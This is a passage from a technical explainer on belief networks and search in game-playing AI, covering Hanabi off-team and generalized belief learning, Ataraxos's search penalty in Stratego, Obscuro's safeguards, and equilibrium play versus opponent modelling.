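The main tests used 10,000 training steps per decision, although 1,000 worked equally well in a test without search. Even 1,000 steps may be too slow for programs like DeepStack and ReBeL, which need new beliefs at many points within a single search. Errors can also accumulate, because each belief supplies the samples for the next. The program must also be able to simulate the policy the players are currently using, which it cannot do for a human stranger.

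### Preparing for unfamiliar partners

A program can also prepare its belief before the game for positions that other policies would reach. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues studied this in off-belief learning, a training method for Hanabi. The method trains a series of policies, each interpreting past actions as if the previous policy had chosen them. The series starts with random play, so the players cannot develop arbitrary codes that a stranger would not understand.

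The first belief network therefore learns from random games, which are short and score close to zero. But the program then uses this network to train a policy that scores about 20 in much longer games, which are unlike any in the network's training data.

*Off-team belief learning* lets the better policy play the real games. At each turn, the program draws a possible hidden state from the belief and simulates what the random policy would do there. It trains the belief network on the result, then returns to the real game and makes the better policy's move. The network still learns what the random policy's actions mean, but in positions that the better policy reaches.

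Cui and colleagues tested this in a harder version of Hanabi, which allowed two mistakes instead of three before the team lost all its points. They ran the test with and without the check that normally rejects impossible hands. Without it, the ordinary belief produced a possible hand on only about 83% of turns, compared with more than 99.5% for the off-team belief. When programs from separate training runs played together, switching to the off-team belief raised the first trained policy's average score from 16.71 to 21.15 without the check and from 20.17 to 21.05 with it. Much of the larger gain therefore came from avoiding impossible hands. Cui and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic that does not converge to an exact solution.

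Another approach is to train one belief network on games played by many different policies. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) used 13 Hanabi programs that averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 6.26 with one another. One program might hint "green" to mean that the teammate's rightmost card is playable, while another might hint "yellow".

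A belief network trained on games from six or twelve of these programs predicted the cards in an unfamiliar program's games almost as well as a network trained on that program's own games. Muglich and colleagues then trained a new player to cooperate with six of the programs and tested it with the other seven.

| New player | Average score with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|
| No belief network | 10.29 |
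| Search with a belief from one partner's games | 11.32 |
| Search with a belief from six partners' games | 12.01 |
| Belief from six partners' games as an input, no search | 12.36 |

Adding search to the player in the last row raised its score only to 12.47, which was not a significant gain. Combined with search, beliefs from these programs also raised a player's score from 17.49 to 18.99 when it cooperated with programs trained by another method.

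A score of 12 is still only half of what these programs score when playing with copies of themselves. This may be because an accurate belief helps the new player interpret its partner's actions but does not help the partner interpret the new player's hints.

A small sample of a partner's games may help a policy play with that partner. Cui and colleagues trained a new policy with the addition of 3,200 games by a program that imitates human players. The policy's score with that program rose from 16.19 to 16.64, and it lost 29% fewer games by playing a wrong card. The rise in score was only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

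### Protecting search from its own predictions

Ataraxos does not model its specific opponent. Its belief, rollouts and value estimates all treat the opponent as another Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues used dropout to help the belief network handle human play, but they did not test the program without dropout.

They did vary *β*, the strength of the penalty that keeps the search close to the move network's policy.

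| Search setting | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| *β* = 0.05 | 2160 | 2124–2201 |
| *β* = 0.02, the setting for the match against Niemeijer | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| *β* = 0, no penalty | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

When *β* is zero, the network's probabilities disappear from the formula, leaving only the weak pull towards random moves, which has a coefficient of 0.002. A lead of 0.01 in estimated value then multiplies a move's relative weight by e^(0.01/0.002), or about 148, instead of 1.58. A tiny difference between two estimates can therefore lead the program to choose a move that its network would almost never make.

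Sokota and colleagues blame quirks of the program's own move network. For example, if the network moved strong pieces away from unidentified ones too readily, the rollouts would favour chasing strong pieces with a Scout. A human who did not retreat would capture the Scout.

Random error may also contribute, since with 25 legal moves and 40 guessed arrangements, the move with the best average may just have been lucky. Playing the search without a penalty against the plain move network would help to separate these explanations. If the search is exploiting the network's habits, it should do well against that network even though it does badly against others.

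Obscuro has no trained policy to stay close to, so it relies on other safeguards. One is to assume that the opponent can see everything in a newly sampled position, so its plan there cannot depend on deception.

Obscuro also has to set the payoff that the simulated opponent can take instead of playing on from the new position. Zhang and Sandholm use Stockfish's evaluation or the expected value from Obscuro's previous search, whichever is lower for Obscuro. Suppose the previous search gave Obscuro an expected value of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. If Stockfish rates the new position at 0.8, the payoff is 0.1, so Obscuro does not have to distort its plan to protect an advantage that the previous search had not predicted. If Stockfish rates the position at −0.5, the payoff is −0.5.

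Obscuro's weights for the opponent's information sets are a compromise between relying on its prediction of the opponent and ignoring it. Earlier methods weighted every set equally, and Zhang and Sandholm call their mixture more optimistic. In theory, any nonzero weights work. In practice, the weights matter when the program cannot reach its target in every information set and must choose where to fall short.

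Suppose Obscuro is below its target in two information sets, and its previous search gave them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The mixture gives them weights of 70% and 30%. A policy change that gains 0.05 in the likely set and loses 0.1 in the unlikely one is then worth 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.005, so Obscuro accepts it. With equal weights, the change would be worth −0.025, and Obscuro would reject it.

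The mixture did slightly better than equal weights in games against another version of Obscuro, whose behaviour the previous search could predict unusually well. Its advantage may be smaller against humans.

### Equilibrium play or a model of the opponent

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy keeps its guarantee even when the belief about the opponent is wrong. In Kuhn poker, for example, an equilibrium player with a queen sometimes calls a bet. If the opponent never bluffs, each of these calls loses a chip, but the player still does no worse overall than against an equilibrium opponent, because the opponent misses the pots that bluffing would sometimes have won. Safe subgame solving extends this protection to search because it doesn't need an estimate of the opponent's real range.

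An equilibrium player can miss chances to exploit a predictable opponent. In the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game, an equilibrium player only breaks even against someone who always chooses Rock. A player who predicts Rock can choose Paper and win one point per game, but loses two points whenever the opponent chooses Scissors. Always choosing Paper therefore gains points on average only if the opponent is more than twice as likely to choose Rock as Scissors. Choosing Paper half the time and following the equilibrium policy otherwise would win an average of half a point per game against constant Rock and lose an average of at most one point per game against constant Scissors.

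Such predictions are risky against strong human opponents, who can change their habits once a program starts to rely on them. Ataraxos's policy is not an exact equilibrium, but its win over Niemeijer suggests that a program can beat an expert without modeling that person.

Human players may also misjudge a program's pieces if they assume it plays like a human. According to Sokota and colleagues, players found Ataraxos's pieces hard to identify from their movements. The program put its Flag in a back corner more often than humans do, and it used some bluffs that humans consider too risky.

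A model of the opponent is more useful when there are many recorded games and the opponent does not adapt. Bertram and colleagues' network for reconnaissance blind chess was given the names of common opponents. It identified the true board far more often against attacker, which has a few fixed plans, than against StrangeFish2. Neither Sokota and colleagues nor Zhang and Sandholm compared their programs with versions that learned to exploit a particular opponent, so their matches do not show how much more the programs could have won by doing so.

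In Hanabi, a player cannot rely on an equilibrium guarantee. The 13 programs in Muglich and colleagues' tests played very well with copies of themselves but very poorly with one another. A player paired with an unfamiliar partner has to learn that partner's conventions or give hints that the partner can understand without shared conventions.
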